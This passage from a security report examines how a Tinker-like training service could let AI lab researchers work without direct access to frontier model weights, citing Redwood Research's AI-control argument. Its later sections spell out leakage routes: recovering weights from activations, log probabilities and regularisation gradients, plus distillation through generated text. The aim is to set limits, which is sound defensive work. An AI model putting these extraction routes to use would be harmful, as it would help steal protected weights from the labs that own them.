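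Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* also describes an early version of a faster method in Tinker. It converts the loss function into a list of arithmetic operations and runs them on the server, where the server supports this. The function may use only PyTorch and basic mathematics, cannot branch on a tensor's values, and returns single numbers. A laboratory could accept other new operations in the same way, but the documented checks run on the researcher's computer, where malicious code could skip them, so the laboratory's server would have to repeat them.

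### What users can download

Tinker can export weights too. The call `save_weights_external` converts a run's weights to a standard format, and the service then issues a temporary download address for each file. Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* lists commands that download a training checkpoint directly or upload it to Hugging Face as an adapter, but these commands do not accept checkpoints saved for sampling.

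Thinking Machines' older page *Downloading Weights* describes the downloaded archive as the adapter's weights and settings. Customers can get the base model elsewhere, so exporting an adapter doesn't reveal any of Thinking Machines' secrets.

A closed laboratory would have to decide whether to allow such exports. An adapter is useless without its base model, but it can contain the results of valuable fine-tuning. The sizes of its matrices also reveal the widths of the model's layers. The example files in Tinker's documentation are between 88 and 306 MB, small enough that most bandwidth limits would not block them.

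The danger is much greater if the service trains all the weights, because the same export call would release the whole model. Together AI's *API Reference* describes a training server that has Tinker-compatible calls and accepts both LoRA and full-weight sessions, so the interface does not limit a laboratory to training adapters.

The safest choice is to leave export out of the research interface and put it in a separate program that requires two people's approval. Tinker can encrypt exported files, but the script that requests the export chooses the keys, so a malicious script could choose its own. The download addresses are also risky because anyone who obtains one can use it until it expires. The string that identifies a sampler in Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* is safer because it contains no credentials, so someone who found it in a log could do nothing with it alone.

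### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two data mixtures, starting from step 10,000 of the running example. Tinker could not run this experiment because it trains only adapters, but a service that trains all the weights could accept the same kinds of request.

| Request | What the service does | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| List the run's checkpoints | Looks up its records | Names, dates and sizes |
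| Branch twice from step 10,000, with optimizer state | Loads the 14 TB state into two groups of accelerators | Two run identifiers |
| Train each variant for 500 steps | Computes gradients and updates the weights | The loss at each step |
| Save both for evaluation | Encrypts and stores 2 TB for each | Two handles |
| Put 1,000 questions to each | Generates the answers | The answers as text |
| Delete the worse variant | Removes its files | Confirmation |

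If an answer averages 500 tokens and each token takes 4 bytes, the evaluation returns 2 MB per variant. An ordinary evaluation job would load 2 TB of weights to do the same work.

Training could return much more data. With 4 million tokens in a step, a log probability for every token would take 16 MB per step, or 16 GB over the 1,000 steps of both variants. The average loss alone would take about 4 KB over the same steps. The service could therefore return averages by default and reserve per-token log probabilities for small batches.

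Handles also reduce the number of stored copies. Tinker's `copy_weights` call gives another project a handle to the same stored data, so sharing a checkpoint with a colleague creates no extra files to protect.

Tinker's deletion rules suit its customers better than they would suit a lab. Tinker keeps a checkpoint indefinitely unless the user sets an expiry time, and the owner of a run can permanently delete all its checkpoints with one command. A lab would want experimental checkpoints to expire by default. It should also let a job delete only the checkpoints that job created, so that a compromised script can't destroy the main run's checkpoints.

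### How much research could work this way

*The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* (Redwood Research, 2025) argues that most research at frontier AI companies could be done without direct access to dangerous weights, meaning the weights of models more capable than those available at the time. Redwood, an AI safety group, had early access to Tinker and gave Thinking Machines bug reports in return.

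Redwood's "informed guess" is that 90% of the frontier-company researchers whose work involves fine-tuning run their scripts on machines that can access the weights. It cites no survey or measurement for this figure.

The argument is that different kinds of research need different levels of access. Most work on reinforcement learning, new training environments and the effect of training on a model's personality could use an interface like Tinker's. Pre-training research mostly uses small models, and performance engineers can usually work with early checkpoints of large ones. Redwood sees interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, as the main field that needs detailed access to the strongest models.

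Redwood adds that the change would be worthwhile even if 10% of researchers still needed the weights, since a laboratory could watch those few more closely. That argument is reasonable for accidents and for insiders acting alone. But a state would target the remaining 10%, and it would need only one successful theft. The benefit against a state therefore depends on how much better the laboratory can protect a small group than its whole research staff.

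### Work that resists the interface

If work needs more than the standard requests, a laboratory can add a reviewed operation to the service or have researchers use a small model or an early checkpoint. It can also make a supervised exception and let a researcher work with the real weights inside the enclave, on a machine with no outgoing connection. A second person would approve the purpose beforehand and check whatever leaves the enclave. Redwood discusses interpretability, quantization and optimizers, and the other judgments in the table follow from what each task has to read and return.

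| Work | Reviewed operation | Small or early checkpoint | Supervised exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merging | Good fit | Useful for choosing a method | Rarely needed |
| Format conversion | Good fit | Enough to test a converter | Rarely needed |
| Quantization | Good for established methods | Good for developing new ones | For faults that appear only in the final model |
| Optimizer research | Possible for simple update rules | Usually enough | For unusual large-scale tests |
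| Interpretability | Good for standard measurements | Good for developing methods | For open-ended study of the strongest models |
| Debugging a diverged run | Good for statistics and replays | Often fails to reproduce the fault | For faults that the statistics do not explain |

Merging combines the weights of several checkpoints into one model. To average six checkpoints, as SKT did, a researcher would send one request with six handles and get back a seventh for the merged model. The service should merge only checkpoints it saved itself. If researchers could upload a model and choose how to combine each layer, an attacker could keep one secret layer, replace all the others with simple known ones, and work out the secret layer from the merged model's outputs.

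Format conversion works just as well inside the service, provided that the converted checkpoint stays there. Wan and colleagues' engineers had to adapt a conversion script for each new case, and a fixed list of reviewed conversions would replace most of those scripts.

Quantization stores weights in fewer bits to make a model cheaper to run. Redwood thinks researchers may need to study it on the models they plan to deploy. Researchers could still develop a method on a large public model, then submit the finished code for review. The service would run the code on the secret model and return a handle to the quantized version, along with the loss in accuracy.

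Redwood expects small models to be enough for work on optimizers. A service could also accept simple update rules in the restricted form that Tinker uses for loss functions. That would cover Adam, which updates each weight separately. But Muon processes whole matrices that may be spread over several ranks, so new methods of that kind would need reviewed code.

Early checkpoints of a secret model also need protection. They have the same layer names and shapes as the final model, and a thief who continues training from one saves what the laboratory had spent to reach that point. For a $200 million run, a checkpoint at 5% would be worth about $10 million in computing. Redwood is less worried about a thief learning the model's architecture, because it thinks architecture changes account for a minority of algorithmic progress since the transformer, the design behind current language models.

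Interpretability researchers often want a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. These can reveal the weights almost directly. If a layer multiplies its inputs X by a weight matrix W, its outputs are

Y = XW, so W = X⁻¹Y

when X is square and its rows are independent. For a matrix 16,384 numbers wide and high, activations from 16,384 tokens would be enough, apart from rounding errors. They would take about 1.1 GB in bf16, only twice the size of the matrix itself. The service could safely offer narrower operations, such as finding the 20 texts that most strongly activate a chosen feature, or switching a feature off and measuring how the answers change. Researchers exploring an unfamiliar behavior may not know in advance which measurements they need, and for them a supervised exception is probably unavoidable.

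Debugging a diverged run, one whose error has suddenly risen, is the hardest case because it is open-ended and urgent. The service could report the size of the gradients in each layer, find the first invalid number, or rerun the last few steps without a suspicious batch. If none of this explains the fault, an engineer has to look at the tensors. Somebody must be available to approve that, even at night, because the run may be paused until then. If approval is slow, managers will be tempted to give engineers permanent access.

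### What the interface costs researchers

According to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines' first official product is here*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy thinks Tinker leaves users about 90% of their control over algorithms and removes about 90% of the trouble of running infrastructure. Like Redwood's figure, this is an expert's impression. It also doesn't show that Tinker would give a frontier laboratory enough control, because the laboratory's most original work may depend on the 10% that users lose.

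Redwood's main doubt is about efficiency, because every request has to cross a network and general-purpose code may be slower than code written for one experiment. Tinker's delays come largely from sharing machines. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* describes a pool of machines that trains several customers' adapters together in repeated cycles. According to an older Thinking Machines page, *Async and Futures*, each cycle takes about 10 seconds, and a script with no request waiting misses the next cycle.

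A script that requests the gradients and the update together can complete 1,000 training steps in about 2.8 hours. If it waits for the gradients before requesting the update, each step takes at least two cycles, so the total is at least 5.6 hours.

A large run with its own accelerators would not need these shared cycles. A message between machines in one building takes well under a millisecond, which hardly matters in a training step of several seconds. The delay would matter more to a researcher who checks the result of each small operation before choosing the next.

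Sharing lets the service use its accelerators more efficiently by processing many adapters in one batch. This efficiency gain disappears when each experiment trains the full model. Redwood expects automated AI research to put more effort into computational efficiency, which would make any waste in the interface a bigger drawback.

Lost flexibility seems a bigger obstacle than lost speed. Tinker users can choose an adapter's size and which groups of layers to train, but they cannot define a new kind of layer. At a laboratory, someone would have to write and review server code for each such change.

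Redwood expects researchers to want an interface like Tinker's even if they could access the weights directly, and points out that they already prefer central inference servers to running their own. Neither Redwood nor Karpathy measured how quickly people work with Tinker compared with direct access. A laboratory could test this on public models by giving some teams an interface like Tinker's and similar teams direct access to the weights.

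### The service as a target

Researchers, or malicious code in their scripts, could also attack the service. Redwood considers the servers "wildly easier" to defend than weights that researchers can access directly. This is plausible for the interface, which has a few dozen calls with fixed kinds of data. However, the service also contains a machine-learning framework, accelerator drivers and the model's own code, all of which become part of the trusted code base. These change less often than experiments do but are far larger than an isolated checkpoint writer.

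A serious flaw in a central service could expose every model it holds, whereas a compromised training job may reach only its own. Separate copies of the service, each with its own keys, for the most valuable models would limit the damage but sacrifice the efficiency of sharing.

Like the isolated writer, the service should accept only plain data and never unpickle a request. The research side can also be small. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a client that does not need PyTorch.

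### What returned values can reveal

Even a perfectly secure service reveals something about the weights in every answer. The dependable way to limit this leakage is to cap the total size of the answers, since 1 GB of answers can contain at most 1 GB of information about the weights, or 0.05% of their 2 TB. Small leaks can still be valuable, so the kind of data returned matters too.

Log probabilities can expose a model's last layer. That layer multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to produce a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the vector has 16,384 numbers, every complete list of scores is a combination of the same 16,384 patterns. Someone who collects slightly more than 16,384 lists can calculate the vector's width and recover the matrix up to an unknown mixing of its columns. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, this takes about 13 GB of log probabilities and reveals about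 0.3% of the model's weights.

Tinker lets users specify the tokens whose log probabilities they want, and its server limits how many tokens each request can cover. A user could still cover the whole vocabulary over many requests. A laboratory therefore needs to limit the total across requests or return log probabilities only for the tokens in the training or test data.

Gradients can even reveal the weights themselves. A common training method keeps weights small by adding a penalty of ½w² for each weight w. The gradient of that penalty is w, so a service that returned it would return the weights. Tinker's custom losses receive only log probabilities, so they cannot include such a penalty. However, Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* lists gradients among the results of `forward_backward` without specifying which ones. A laboratory's service should keep all gradients for individual weights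 internal and return at most the overall size of each layer's gradient.

Logs and debug dumps need similar care because nobody designs them as outputs. Numerical software may print part of a tensor in an error message, and a dump of a process's memory can contain its whole shard. A laboratory might start with limits such as these:

| Returned value | Permitted form | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training metric | One number from an approved list | Four significant digits, once per step |
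| Log probabilities | Values for tokens in the supplied text | Small batches and a daily total |
| Gradients | One size per layer | Once per step |
| Error | A code from a fixed list | No free text |
| Debug dump | None | Supervised exceptions only |
| Generated text | Tokens | A daily total for each project |

Generated text needs a separate limit because a thief can use it to train an imitation of the model without obtaining any of the original weights. Companies already train their models on the outputs of public ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data from open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of its own model, Inkling. Ten billion tokens take about 40 GB, so a limit chosen to protect 2 TB of weights could allow that much text to leave within days.

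Like the network limits on training hosts, these totals must cover the whole laboratory as well as each project, because a compromised package could collect a little information through each of several hundred experiments.
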